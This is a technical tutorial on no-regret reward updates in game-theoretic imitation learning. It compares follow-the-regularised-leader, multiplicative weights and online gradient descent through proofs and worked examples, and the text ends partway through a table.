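# No-regret updates of the reward in imitation games: follow-the-regularised-leader, multiplicative weights and online gradient descent compared

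## Imitation as a game between a reward and a policy

In imitation learning, a program learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. The most direct method, behavioural cloning, trains the program to copy the expert's action in each recorded situation. Inverse reinforcement learning instead searches for a reward function, a rule that scores situations, under which the expert does well, and trains the program to earn that reward. This is useful because people can often demonstrate a task whose goal they could not write down as a formula. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) used the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and the nearness of pedestrians, and Abbeel and Ng doubted that they could specify how much weight to give each.

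Many imitation methods amount to a game between a reward player and a policy player, also called the learner. In each of many rounds, the reward player picks a reward under which the expert scores higher than the learner, and the learner picks a policy that does well under that reward. The reward player needs a rule for revising its pick between rounds. Online learning, the theory of repeated decisions against an unpredictable opponent, offers three standard rules: follow-the-regularised-leader, multiplicative weights and online gradient descent. Whether the choice of rule matters depends on how the game is built.

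### Policies, rewards and features

A Markov decision process is the usual model of acting step by step. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later steps count for less. Normally it also includes a reward for each state. In imitation that reward is missing, and the learner instead has demonstrations, which are trajectories that the expert produced. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the expected discounted sum of rewards from following it.

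Abbeel and Ng assumed that the missing reward is linear. Someone lists k features φ(s) of a state, such as whether the car has just hit another or whether it is in the middle lane, and the true reward is w\*·φ(s) for some unknown vector of weights w\*. The value of a policy under any weights w then splits into two factors:

value of π under w = w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) | π ].

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, the expected discounted total of each feature. These k numbers determine how well the policy does under every reward in the family, regardless of the number of states. The learner can estimate the expert's vector, μ_E, by averaging discounted feature totals over the demonstrations.

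### Playing against the worst reward

The imitation gap is the expert's value minus the learner's:

ℓ(w, π) = w·(μ_E − μ(π)).

The reward player chooses w from an allowed set W to raise the gap, and the learner chooses π to lower it. The learner's problem is therefore

min over π of max over w in W of w·(μ_E − μ(π)).

The learner does not know w\*, so it cannot minimise ℓ(w\*, π) directly. But if w\* is in W, the gap under w\* is at most the largest gap over W, so a policy that trails the expert by at most 0.1 under the worst reward in W also trails by at most 0.1 under w\*. The learner therefore does not need to identify w\*, and Abbeel and Ng say their algorithm may fail to recover it. Swamy (2021), in *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning*, argues that if it is unclear which measure of difference between learner and expert is right, the learner can minimise the worst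 of them, which leads to the same maximum.

The argument depends on the assumption that w\* is in W. Abbeel and Ng allow the true reward to differ from every linear combination of the features by some residual, and they find that the learner's shortfall can then grow in proportion to the largest size of that residual. The learner also has to estimate μ_E from a finite set of demonstrations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that if the learner solves the game exactly with this estimate, its true gap is at most twice the estimate's largest error on any reward in the class. The error enters once when the learner aims at the estimate and again when its result is measured against the real expert. For linear rewards, the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of demonstrations, and no rule for updating the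 reward can remove it.

Rewards need not be linear. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, write the same game with a general reward function f, where the gap is the expert's value under f minus the learner's. When f is a neural network, researchers usually call it a discriminator, meaning a classifier that learns to separate expert trajectories from the learner's, or a critic that scores them. The learner then uses the discriminator as its reward, as Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) describe in *EvIL*. The reward player is whatever procedure trains the discriminator.

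### Who moves first

The game is zero-sum because the learner loses whatever the reward player gains. Moving second seems better, since that player can see what the other has done, and a small example shows when it does help. A car can reach a town by a left road or a right road, and the expert takes each half the time. The first feature counts trips by the left road and the second counts trips by the right, so μ_E = (0.5, 0.5). The reward player may choose any non-negative weights that sum to one. Suppose the learner has only two policies, always left with μ = (1, 0) and always right with μ = (0, 1).

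If the learner commits to a road first, the reward player puts all the weight on the other road and the gap is 0.5. If the reward player commits first, its best choice is to weight the roads equally, and the gap is 0 whichever road the learner takes.

The learner can also randomise. Abbeel and Ng define a mixture policy as one that picks a policy at random at the start of an episode and follows it to the end. Its feature expectations are the weighted average of those of the policies it mixes. An even mixture of left and right has μ = (0.5, 0.5), which gives a gap of 0 under every reward, and the order of play no longer matters.

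What the coin did was to make the learner's set of options convex, so that it contains every point on the line between any two of its members. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, use this to apply a well-known theorem about zero-sum games. A finite decision process has a finite, though enormous, number of deterministic policies, so a mixture is a probability distribution over a finite list. Their weights w are also a distribution, over features. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then gives

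min over π of max over w of ℓ(w, π) = max over w of min over π of ℓ(w, π) = v,

and the common number v is the value of the game. Sion's theorem extends the swap to any reward class that is convex and compact (closed and bounded, when there are finitely many weights), provided that the learner's set is convex too. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* puts the intuition in terms of a judge and an imitator: either the judge has one linear classifier that the imitator cannot fool, or the imitator has a combination of strategies that no such classifier can tell from the real thing.

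An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Algorithms find only approximate equilibria. We adapt the definition of an ε-equilibrium in *No-Regret Dynamics in the Fenchel Game* (Wang, Abernethy and Levy, 2021) to imitation. A policy and a reward form an ε-equilibrium if the gap is at most v + ε when the policy is paired with any reward, and at least v − ε when the reward is paired with any policy.

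The value v depends on the class W. If W contains −w whenever it contains w, and the learner can match the expert, then v = 0, because the reward player can always secure at least zero by flipping a sign and the learner can secure zero by matching. With non-negative weights, as in Syed and Schapire, v can be negative. This happens when some mixture beats the expert on every feature, and the solution of the game then outperforms the expert whatever the true weights are. Using non-negative weights requires knowing beforehand which features are good and which are bad.

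When the reward is fixed, some deterministic policy is optimal, so the learner gains nothing by mixing policies. It needs a mixture only when it must do well against all the rewards in the class at once. The policy that an algorithm finally returns has to do this. Abbeel and Ng note that with k features, a mixture of k + 1 policies is enough to match the feature expectations of any larger mixture.

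### One round of play, and regret

In each round, the reward player announces wₜ and the learner looks for a policy πₜ that does well under wₜ, by planning if it knows the transition probabilities and by trial and error (reinforcement learning) if it does not. The reward player then sees the vector μ_E − μ(πₜ) and uses it to choose wₜ₊₁. The search for a policy is the inner loop, which takes nearly all the computation, and the revision of the reward is the outer loop. For linear rewards, the reward player can use this vector to calculate how any w would have scored against πₜ, including those it did not play.

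Regret measures how well the reward player has used that feedback. It is the score of the best single reward in hindsight, less the score of the rewards actually played:

Regret(T) = max over w in W of Σₜ ℓ(w, πₜ) − Σₜ ℓ(wₜ, πₜ).

In the two-road example, suppose the reward player starts with all the weight on the left road, and then each time chooses the reward that would have been best against the learner's last policy.

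| Round | Weights (left, right) | Learner takes | Gap under those weights | μ_E − μ(πₜ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | left | −0.5 | (−0.5, +0.5) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | right | −0.5 | (+0.5, −0.5) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | left | −0.5 | (−0.5, +0.5) |
| Total | | | −1.5 | (−0.5, +0.5) |

The totals in the last column show that the best fixed choice was (0, 1), which would have scored +0.5 against these three policies. The regret is therefore 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2. If play continues this way, regret grows by an average of 0.5 a round. A more cautious reward player might start at (0.6, 0.4) and shift only 0.2 of the weight after each round. It plays (0.6, 0.4), (0.4, 0.6), (0.6, 0.4) and faces the same three policies, but loses only 0.1 each round. Its regret is 0.8 after three rounds and averages 0.1 a round over a long run. A no-regret algorithm is an update rule that brings the average regret per round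 down to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the opponent does.

Regret holds the learner's policies fixed, so it ignores how the learner would have responded to a different reward. If the reward player had announced (0, 1) three times, the learner would have gone right three times and the gap would have been −0.5 in every round. Regret is therefore a modest standard, which a reward player can meet without any model of how the learner chooses its policies.

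The reward player also keeps its regret guarantee when the policy player sees its choice before replying. *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) studies a repeated game in which one side commits to a distribution over its options and the other may choose its reply knowing that distribution. The paper's multiplicative-weights rule bounds the first side's regret for any sequence of replies. In imitation, the reward player is the side that commits.

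### Which player needs a memory

The learner in the table has no regret, even though it keeps no memory of earlier rounds. It sees wₜ before it acts and plays a best response, a policy that is optimal for wₜ. It therefore does at least as well as any fixed policy in each round, and so also over all rounds combined. If its policy is only within ε of optimal in each round, its average regret is at most ε. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour make the same observation, and add that this approach requires solving a full reinforcement-learning problem in every round.

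The reward player has to choose a reward before it knows the policy player's reply. The last round is a poor guide, as the table shows, because the learner's policy has changed by the time the new reward arrives. A record of all the earlier rounds protects the reward player from this, whether it is an explicit sum of the vectors μ_E − μ(πₜ) or a current position shaped by past steps. Swamy describes no-regret play as slow and stable, choosing what is best over the history, and best response as fast, choosing what is best against the other player's latest move. The same pairing occurs outside imitation. Wang and colleagues show that the Frank–Wolfe method and gradient descent with averaging, two classical ways of minimising a convex function, are each a game between one player who uses the history and one who replies to the move just made.

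In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) consider algorithms in which one player runs a no-regret rule and the other best-responds. They call an algorithm dual when the reward player runs the no-regret rule and primal when the policy player does. They class Abbeel and Ng's method as dual and GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning, a popular neural-network method) as primal. Later papers use the terms less strictly. Sapora and colleagues call an algorithm primal when both players take small no-regret steps, and *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes both players as no-regret without using either label. The 2023 paper by Swamy and colleagues lists Syed and Schapire's algorithm as primal. That looks like a slip, since the algorithm updates the reward weights multiplicatively and computes a near-optimal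 policy for them in every round, which makes it dual by the 2021 definition.

With dual algorithms, it is also unclear what to return at the end, because the last policy is only a reply to the last reward. In the two-road example, that policy always goes left or always goes right, and either one trails the expert by 0.5 if the true reward favours the other road. Swamy and colleagues observe that the policies of a dual algorithm tend to change abruptly as the reward changes, and that their average is close to equilibrium but awkward to use. They give the learner a bonus for randomness (entropy regularisation), which lets them extract a single policy. Without this bonus, the usual output is the uniform mixture of all the policies found.

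In their pseudocode for the dual arrangement, Swamy and colleagues (2023) note that any no-regret algorithm can be used for the reward step. They use follow-the-regularised-leader, and remark that multiplicative weights or online gradient descent would give similar guarantees in the corresponding step for a policy player. The choice of algorithm can still affect how many rounds are needed. In Syed and Schapire's guarantee for multiplicative weights, the number of rounds grows with ln k, while in the guarantee for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm it grows with k ln k.

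## How low regret on the reward gives a near-equilibrium

Suppose the game has run for N rounds. The reward player has announced w₁, …, w_N, and the learner has replied with policies π₁, …, π_N. (The letter T, which counted rounds in the definition of regret, from here on stands for the number of steps in an episode.) Let π̄ be the uniform mixture of the N policies. If every πₜ is an ε-best response to wₜ, then the largest gap that any reward in W can find against π̄ is at most

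v + ε + Regret(N)/N,

where v is the value of the game. Under a no-regret rule the last term goes to zero, so the mixture comes within ε of the best result that any policy can secure against the worst reward.

Freund and Schapire introduced the technique in 1996 for games given by a matrix of losses, and used it again in their journal article *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). In their version the minimising player learns and the maximising player replies. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) gives the proof for the arrangement that imitation needs, where the maximising player runs the no-regret rule and a reinforcement-learning algorithm supplies the replies.

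### The proof line by line

1. max over w of ℓ(w, π̄) = max over w of (1/N) Σₜ ℓ(w, πₜ)
2. = (1/N) Σₜ ℓ(wₜ, πₜ) + Regret(N)/N
3. ≤ v + ε + Regret(N)/N

Line 1 holds because the gap is linear in feature expectations, and the mixture follows each policy with probability 1/N, so its feature expectations are the average of theirs. Line 2 is the definition of regret, divided by N and rearranged. The largest gap against the mixture therefore exactly equals the average gap over the N rounds plus the average regret.

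Only line 3 depends on how well the learner responds to the reward. An ε-best response to wₜ leaves a gap at most ε above the smallest gap that any policy could achieve under wₜ. That smallest gap is at most v, because v is the largest value it can take over all the rewards the reward player could pick. Each round's gap is therefore at most v + ε, and so is the average.

A similar argument covers the average reward w̄ = (1/N) Σₜ wₜ:

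min over π of ℓ(w̄, π) ≥ (1/N) Σₜ [min over π of ℓ(wₜ, π)] ≥ (1/N) Σₜ ℓ(wₜ, πₜ) − ε ≥ v − ε − Regret(N)/N.

The first step holds because a learner who can choose a new policy for each reward does at least as well as one who must use the same policy for all of them. The last step uses lines 1 and 2 and the fact that, for any policy, some reward gives a gap of at least v. So π̄ and w̄ form an equilibrium to within ε + Regret(N)/N.

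As an example, the table compares three reward players in the two-road game, whose value is 0. Each plays an even number of rounds against a learner that best-responds exactly.

| Reward player | Average gap played | Average regret | Largest gap against the mixture | Bound from line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always (1, 0) | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Jumps between (1, 0) and (0, 1) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
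| Alternates between (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The reward player in the top row never revises its reward. The learner goes left every time and beats the expert under the announced reward, but the mixture contains only that one policy, which trails the expert by 0.5 if the true reward favours the right road. In the middle row, the average regret never shrinks to zero, but the mixture is still perfect. Low regret is therefore sufficient for a good mixture but not necessary. Someone running the algorithm can also compute the largest gap directly, by averaging the vectors μ_E − μ(πₜ) and finding the reward in W that scores highest on the average, and can stop once the gap is small enough, even if the bound does not yet guarantee it.

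The proof does not assume von Neumann's minimax theorem. In line 3, v only has to be the gap that the reward player can secure when it moves first. The left side of line 1 is at least the gap it can secure when it moves second. If best responses are exact and average regret vanishes, the reward player therefore cannot secure a larger gap by moving second than by moving first. This is the difficult half of the theorem, and Freund and Schapire proved it this way.

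### Why any no-regret rule will do

The proof uses only the update rule's regret, Regret(N), so it doesn't matter whether the reward moved in small or large steps, or whether the rule multiplied weights or added gradients to them. Freund and Schapire prove their regret bound for multiplicative weights but call the details of the algorithm "largely unimportant" to the results they build on it. For the same reason, Swamy and colleagues remark in their 2023 footnote that "one could use any other" no-regret algorithm "and have similar guarantees". Their theorem for dual algorithms assumes nothing about the reward player beyond its regret.

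Rules with similar guarantees can still need very different numbers of rounds. If a rule's regret after N rounds is c√N, its average regret falls to α after (c/α)² rounds, where c depends on the rule and on the shape of W.

Lines 1 and 2 of the proof hold even when the reward is a neural network, because a mixture's value under any reward function is the average of its members' values. Convexity of W ensures that the average reward w̄ lies in W. The standard rules' regret bounds also require a convex set, along with a score that is linear or concave in whatever the rule updates. A network's score is generally not concave in its parameters, so those bounds do not apply to it.

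Further rounds do not reduce ε. If the learner's accuracy varies, the average of its errors replaces ε, so the learner can plan coarsely at first and more carefully later. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) calculate how many samples from the environment this requires. When the reward player's average regret falls as 1/N, they let the learner's error in round k be 1/k, and the total number of samples grows roughly as 1/α³ for a target accuracy α. When the average regret falls only as 1/√N, they let the error be 1/√k, and the total grows roughly as 1/α⁴. So although the outer loop takes little computation, how fast it converges affects how many samples the inner loop needs.

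Estimating the learner's feature expectations from sample episodes adds another error. Miryoosefi and colleagues show that if each estimate is within ε₁ of the truth and no reward vector is longer than 1, the bound rises by 2ε₁. One ε₁ accounts for the difference between the true and estimated gaps against the mixture, and the other for the same difference in the gaps played.

### When the policy player has regret too

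Best response is one way to play the policy side, but Zahavy and colleagues give the theorem for policy players in general. They study the problem of minimising a convex function f of the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the case where f is linear, and imitation is a case where f measures how far the learner's occupancy is from the expert's.

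A convex function that meets a mild continuity condition is the maximum of a family of linear functions, each minus a constant. Zahavy and colleagues use this to turn the problem into a game in which a cost player picks the linear function λ. In each round of their meta-algorithm, the cost player chooses λ from the history of occupancy measures, and the policy player receives −λ as its reward and returns a new occupancy measure. The algorithm outputs the average of each player's choices. They call it a meta-algorithm because it does not specify how either player chooses.

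Their Theorem 1, which they take from Abernethy and Wang, states that if the average regrets of the two players are at most ε_K and δ_K after K rounds, then the average occupancy measure is within ε_K + δ_K of the optimum. If the policy player plays best responses, its average regret is at most zero, so the reward player's average regret alone bounds the distance from the optimum.

In the imitation game, the policy player's regret is the total gap it allowed, less the total gap that the best single policy would have allowed against the same rewards. For linear payoffs this gives an exact identity:

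max over w of ℓ(w, π̄) − min over π of ℓ(w̄, π) = (reward player's regret + policy player's regret)/N.

The left side, called the duality gap, is the total amount the two players could gain if each departed from its average while the other stayed put. *Efficient Learning in Polyhedral Games via Best Response Oracles* (2023) states the general version, in which the summed average regret is an upper bound on this gap in any two-player zero-sum game. The identity also explains why the jumping reward player in the table did no harm. Its average regret of 0.5 was cancelled by the −0.5 of the learner, who always saw the reward before choosing a road.

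A policy player that incurs regret can need much less computation per round, since it may improve its policy slightly each time instead of fully solving a new problem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prefer such incremental updates to a nested loop and cite methods whose policy regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds.

### What a best response costs

Swamy and colleagues prove that the number of environment interactions needed to find a policy for each new reward can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. In their example, the learner moves down a tree, choosing one of |A| branches at each of T steps. The tree has |A|^T leaves, which is more than a billion with two actions and 30 steps. The expert always takes the leftmost branch. Every reward in the class is 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else, and the learner discovers a leaf's reward only by reaching it.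 In the worst case, both primal and dual algorithms need on the order of |A|^T interactions to return a policy that trails the expert by less than half of the maximum value.

A better update rule for the outer loop reduces the number of searches but not the work in each one. Even if the reward player puts the reward on the expert's leaf in the first round, the learner still has to search the tree without knowing where that leaf is. Spreading the reward over several leaves doesn't help, because some leaves may hold more than others and the learner has to visit them to find out. Swamy and colleagues use this argument for primal algorithms, where the learner faces the average of all past rewards.

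In practice, the reward player may also send the learner to the wrong place. Wu and colleagues describe the same kind of tree with a reward of 1 on the expert's leaf and a spurious 1 on another leaf, which the learner may have to search the whole tree to find. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the best responses change from round to round, so the learner must repeat the exploration and training becomes unstable.

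The lower bound applies to learners that explore from the starting state and do not use the demonstrations to guide their search. Copying the expert would solve this tree immediately. The bound is consistent with the sample counts of Zahavy and colleagues, which are polynomial in the number of states, because the tree has exponentially many states.

### A learner that only keeps up with the expert

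The learner can avoid the search if it aims lower. An expert-competitive response to w is a policy that does nearly as well as the expert under w, whether or not some third policy would do far better. If the learner's gap under each announced reward is at most ε′, lines 1 and 2 of the proof stand as they are and line 3 becomes

max over w of ℓ(w, π̄) ≤ ε′ + Regret(N)/N.

This result applies Theorem B.2 of Swamy and colleagues to imitation. The theorem covers any game whose payoff is concave for one player and convex for the other, and any fixed comparison strategy can replace the expert. The result is easy to miss, and Swamy and colleagues report that an earlier draft of their paper reached the opposite conclusion. The expert may be far from optimal for a reward chosen to expose the learner, so a learner that stays close to the expert may never find the best response that the usual proof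 requires. However, to match the expert under every reward, the learner only needs to match the expert, on average, under the rewards actually played.

The new bound compares the mixture with the expert, whose gap is 0, instead of with v. This loses nothing if v = 0, but the weaker requirement gives a weaker guarantee if v is negative, which can happen when the weights must be non-negative. In that case, a best-responding learner is guaranteed to approach a policy that beats the expert, while an expert-competitive learner may only match the expert.

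The guarantee for the average reward disappears as well. In the two-road game, take a learner that chooses its road by a fair coin toss every time. Its gap is 0 under every reward, so a reward player that starts at (1, 0) and stays there has no regret. The average reward is then (1, 0), under which a learner could beat the expert by 0.5. So the policy solves the imitation problem even though the policy and the average reward are not close to equilibrium.

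Two existing methods find expert-competitive responses by starting the learner in states taken from the demonstrations. Policy search by dynamic programming works backwards from the last step. At each step, it places the learner in states the expert visited at that step, tries random actions, follows the policies already chosen for the later steps, and picks the policy for that step that does best on the results. No-regret policy iteration instead samples the time step at random and trains one policy for all steps. With either method, the learner only has to choose good actions in states the expert visited, so it does not have to search the tree. Swamy and colleagues bound the number of interactions in each stage by a multiple of T³|A|²/ε², times a factor logarithmic in the sizes of the policy and reward classes. The learner repeats this work in every round, so the total also grows in proportion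 to N. Both methods require a simulator, or something equivalent, that can place the learner in any recorded state.

Their Theorem B.4 gives the resulting guarantee for the true reward r. If J(π, r) is the value of a policy over an episode of T steps, then

J(π_E, r) − J(π̄, r) ≤ δT + εT²,

where δ is the reward player's average regret, measured on the gap per step, and ε is the learner's average error in choosing actions in the expert's states. Multiplying δ by T converts it to a whole episode. The learner's error carries the extra factor of T because of what can happen after a mistake. Suppose the learner errs only at the first step, with probability εT, and the mistake sends it over a cliff for the rest of the episode. Averaged over the T steps its error is just ε, but it loses about T points with probability εT, or εT² in expectation.

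The reward player's regret appears only in δT, so neither a better update rule nor more rounds can reduce the εT² term. The traditional inner loop has the opposite strengths: its loss is linear in T, but its search can be exponential. Swamy and colleagues also tested a compromise that starts some episodes in the expert's states and others at the normal starting point.

The learner does not have to match the expert in every round, because line 3 uses only the average gap across rounds. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* relies on this, since its learners compete with the expert only on average. Miryoosefi and colleagues similarly relax the best response for problems with constraints. When some policy can meet all the constraints, the learner may stop as soon as its reward passes a fixed threshold.

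### Which policy to keep, and what the average reward is worth

The bound on the worst-case gap applies to the mixture π̄. Running it normally means storing all N policies. In a problem small enough to list every state, a single policy can replace it by choosing each action in a state in proportion to how often the mixture takes that action there. Zahavy and colleagues use this formula to recover a policy from an occupancy measure. The new policy has the same occupancy measure as the mixture and therefore the same value under every reward on states and actions. In the two-road game, it takes each road with probability 1/2 at the fork.

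For any given true reward w\*, at least one of the N policies must also meet the bound, because the gaps ℓ(w\*, πₜ) cannot all exceed their average. However, which policy meets it depends on w\*, which the learner does not know. Some of Swamy and colleagues' algorithms return the policy with the lowest validation error, which requires a separate way of measuring performance.

The proof does not guarantee this for the last policy, π_N, because it bounds that policy's gap by v + ε only under the last reward, w_N. More rounds do not help, even if the rewards converge. In the two-road game, the learner still goes entirely left or entirely right as wₜ approaches (0.5, 0.5), depending on which weight is slightly larger.

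The learner cannot, in general, wait for a good reward and then optimise that reward alone. Zahavy and colleagues show in Lemma 1 that for some problems no single fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies as the original goal. Every fixed reward has a deterministic policy among its optima, while some goals, such as visiting all states as evenly as possible, may have no deterministic solution. In the two-road game, for example, the solution is an even split between the roads. Under the weights (0.5, 0.5), however, every policy is optimal, including one that always goes left, and under any other weights the only optimal policy takes a single road. The lemma applies to unregularised learners. With an entropy bonus, each reward has exactly one optimal policy, which can be randomised.

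Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the average reward w̄ falls short of the reward player's optimum by at most the sum of the two average regrets. Low regret therefore makes w̄ nearly as good as any reward at exposing the learner's best policy, but it doesn't guarantee that w̄ is close to w\*. For example, if W is convex and contains −w whenever it contains w, it also contains the reward that is zero everywhere. If the learner can also match the expert, then v = 0, and the zero reward is optimal for the reward player because it yields a gap of 0 against every policy. The average reward can therefore meet its guarantee and contain no information about what the expert was trying to do.

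## The three update rules on one small game

The bound on the mixture policy depends on the update rule only through the rule's regret. In a small game, we can run each rule by hand and see where that regret comes from.

The game has two features, and the expert's feature expectations are μ_E = (0.5, 0.5). The learner has three policies, with feature expectations (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0.6, 0.6) for C. The reward player picks a reward (p, 1 − p) from the simplex, the set of non-negative weights that sum to one. The gap is then 0.5 − p for A, p − 0.5 for B and −0.1 for C. A best-responding learner therefore plays A when p is above 0.6, B when p is below 0.4, and C in between. Any p from 0.4 to 0.6 guarantees the reward player a gap of at least −0.1, and no p guarantees more, so the value is v = −0.1. Policy C beats the expert on both features, and playing C alone is optimal for the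 learner.

After each round the reward player sees the vector gₜ = μ_E − μ(πₜ), whose entries are the scores of the individual features. This vector is (−0.5, 0.5) after A, (0.5, −0.5) after B and (−0.1, −0.1) after C. The gap is w·gₜ, so gₜ is also the gradient of the gap with respect to w, the direction of change in w that raises the gap fastest. The running total is Sₜ = g₁ + … + gₜ.

### Follow-the-leader

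The simplest rule that uses the whole history plays the reward with the highest total so far:

FTL: wₜ₊₁ = the w in W that maximises w·Sₜ.

On the simplex, w·Sₜ is a weighted average of the features' totals, so the feature with the highest total is a leader on its own. Suppose the reward player plays only single features and starts with feature 1. It switches to feature 2 after the learner plays A. After the learner plays B, the totals are tied at (0, 0) and the reward player returns to feature 1. The learner keeps alternating between A and B, as it did between left and right in the two-road game, and over an even number of rounds the regret is again 0.5N. The even mixture of A and B still has a gap of 0 under every reward, but here that is 0.1 worse than the game's value. The learner never plays C, because C is a best response only to rewards that weight both features.

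If the reward player broke the tie at (0, 0) by announcing (0.5, 0.5), the learner would find C in round 3. But FTL can also fail when there are no ties. *Learning in games* (Farina, 2024), a set of lecture notes on no-regret algorithms, gives an example: the two features score (0, ½) in the first round, then alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The leader is always the feature about to score 0, so FTL scores nothing, while each feature alone scores about N/2 over N rounds.

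FTL does better when the learner, too, responds to the whole history. This older procedure, fictitious play, reaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, though Farina warns that it can take exponentially long. In this game, such a learner would respond to the average of the first two rewards, (0.5, 0.5), and choose C in round 2.

### Two penalties, two rules

Follow-the-regularised-leader subtracts a penalty R(w) from the leader's total:

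FTRL: wₜ₊₁ = the w in W that maximises w·Sₜ − R(w)/η.

The penalty R is a convex function that is smallest at the starting reward w₁ and grows as w moves away from it. The larger the step size η, the less the penalty counts. The rule approaches FTL when η is very large, and the reward hardly moves when η is tiny.

*A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (McMahan, 2014) splits the regret of such a rule into two terms. The first is the penalty at the best fixed reward, which accounts for the loss from being held back from that reward. The second is instability, the loss caused when each new vector gₜ shifts the maximiser after the reward player has committed. A stronger penalty raises the first term and lowers the second. FTL has no penalty, so its 0.5 a round in the game above comes entirely from instability.

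Multiplicative weights comes from measuring the distance from w₁ by relative entropy, R(w) = Σᵢ w(i) ln(w(i)/w₁(i)), where w(i) is the weight on feature i. To maximise over weights that sum to one, set the derivative for each feature equal to a common constant λ:

Sₜ(i) − (1/η)[ln(w(i)/w₁(i)) + 1] = λ.

Solving for w(i) gives w₁(i)·exp(η Sₜ(i)) times a factor that is the same for every feature, and that factor must make the weights sum to one. The total Sₜ(i) is the previous total plus gₜ(i), so its exponential is the previous exponential times exp(η gₜ(i)). The reward player can therefore forget the history and update the current weights:

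MW: wₜ₊₁(i) = wₜ(i)·exp(η gₜ(i)) / Zₜ, where Zₜ = Σⱼ wₜ(j)·exp(η gₜ(j)).

No weight ever reaches zero unless it started there, since an exponential is always positive.

Online gradient descent comes from half the squared Euclidean distance, R(w) = ½‖w − w₁‖². Completing the square turns the FTRL objective into

w·Sₜ − ‖w − w₁‖²/(2η) = −‖w − (w₁ + η Sₜ)‖²/(2η) + a constant,

so the maximiser is the point of W closest to w₁ + η Sₜ. As long as that point is itself in W, each round simply adds η gₜ to the current reward. The usual form of the rule projects after every step:

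OGD: wₜ₊₁ = the point of W closest to wₜ + η gₜ.

FTRL is therefore a family of update rules that includes MW, and also OGD as long as its steps stay inside W. The guarantee depends on the penalty, so a report that a method updates its reward by FTRL should also state which penalty it uses.

### When steps and totals give the same rewards

Online mirror descent (OMD) is the general form of the step-by-step rules. It keeps the latest reward in place of the running total:

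OMD: wₜ₊₁ = the w in W that maximises w·gₜ − D(w, wₜ)/η.

D(w, wₜ) is the Bregman divergence of R, which measures how far R(w) lies above the tangent plane to R at wₜ. With the squared-distance penalty, D is ½‖w − wₜ‖² and OMD is the same as OGD. With the entropy penalty, D is the relative entropy of w to wₜ and OMD is the same as MW.

Soleymani, Farina and Jaillet (2026), in *Exact-Form Regret for Gradient Descent, Mirror Descent and Follow-the-Regularized-Leader*, give the exact conditions under which OMD and FTRL produce the same sequence. The losses must be linear, the step size constant, and every reward in the interior of the allowed set. Each OMD step then adds η gₜ to the slope of R at the current reward, and adding up the steps gives FTRL. The entropy penalty guarantees the interior condition on the simplex, because its slope becomes infinite as a weight approaches zero. MW with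 a constant step is therefore always an instance of both OMD and FTRL. The squared distance does not keep rewards in the interior, so OGD can reach the boundary, where the equivalence is no longer guaranteed.

The two ways of projecting differ at the edge. McMahan calls OGD greedy, because it projects and then continues from the projected point, and calls the FTRL version lazy, because it keeps the unprojected total and projects only to output a reward. Suppose p = 0.8 and η = 0.2 in the small game, and a learner who does not best-respond plays B five times and then turns to A. Each B raises p by 0.1 and each A lowers it by 0.1. The greedy version stops at 1 and drops to 0.9 after the first A. The lazy version also outputs 1 after the five rounds of B, but its stored total is 1.3, so it needs four rounds of A to output 0.9. Neither is better in general, since the stored total delays the correction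 if the learner has changed for good but is useful evidence if A was a passing exception.

The rules also differ when the objective has extra terms. Someone who wants a reward with few active features may add a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute weights in each round. McMahan gives an example with a single weight, λ = 0.5 and 16 rounds, in which the gradients after a smaller first one have size 11 and alternate in sign. FTRL keeps the whole accumulated penalty exactly and holds the weight at zero from round 13. Mirror descent replaces past penalties with linear approximations, and its weight keeps jumping between 2.625 and −2.625. The two rules have the same regret bounds. *A Unified View of Regularized Dual Averaging and Mirror Descent with Implicit Updates* (McMahan, 2018) shows that, for quadratic penalties, the two families differ only in where each round's penalty is centred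 and how the rule treats constraints and other non-smooth terms.

Soleymani and colleagues also found a case in which the two rules differ drastically at the edge. They measure how much a player would have gained by replacing every choice w with φ(w), where φ is a fixed function. For one such φ on a square region, mirror descent's regret is of order √N, while an opponent can make FTRL's regret grow in proportion to N. The imitation guarantee still holds, because line 2 of the proof compares the rewards played with a single fixed reward, and against that standard both rules have regret of order √N.

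### The game played out

MW and OGD start from (0.8, 0.2) with η = 0.2, and FTL starts from feature 1. The learner breaks ties in favour of A.

| Round | MW weights | Reply | OGD weights | Reply | FTL weights | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.800, 0.200) | A | (0.8, 0.2) | A | (1, 0) | A |
| 2 | (0.766, 0.234) | A | (0.7, 0.3) | A | (0, 1) | B |
| 3 | (0.728, 0.272) | A | (0.6, 0.4) | A | (1, 0) | A |
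| 4 | (0.687, 0.313) | A | (0.5, 0.5) | C | (0, 1) | B |
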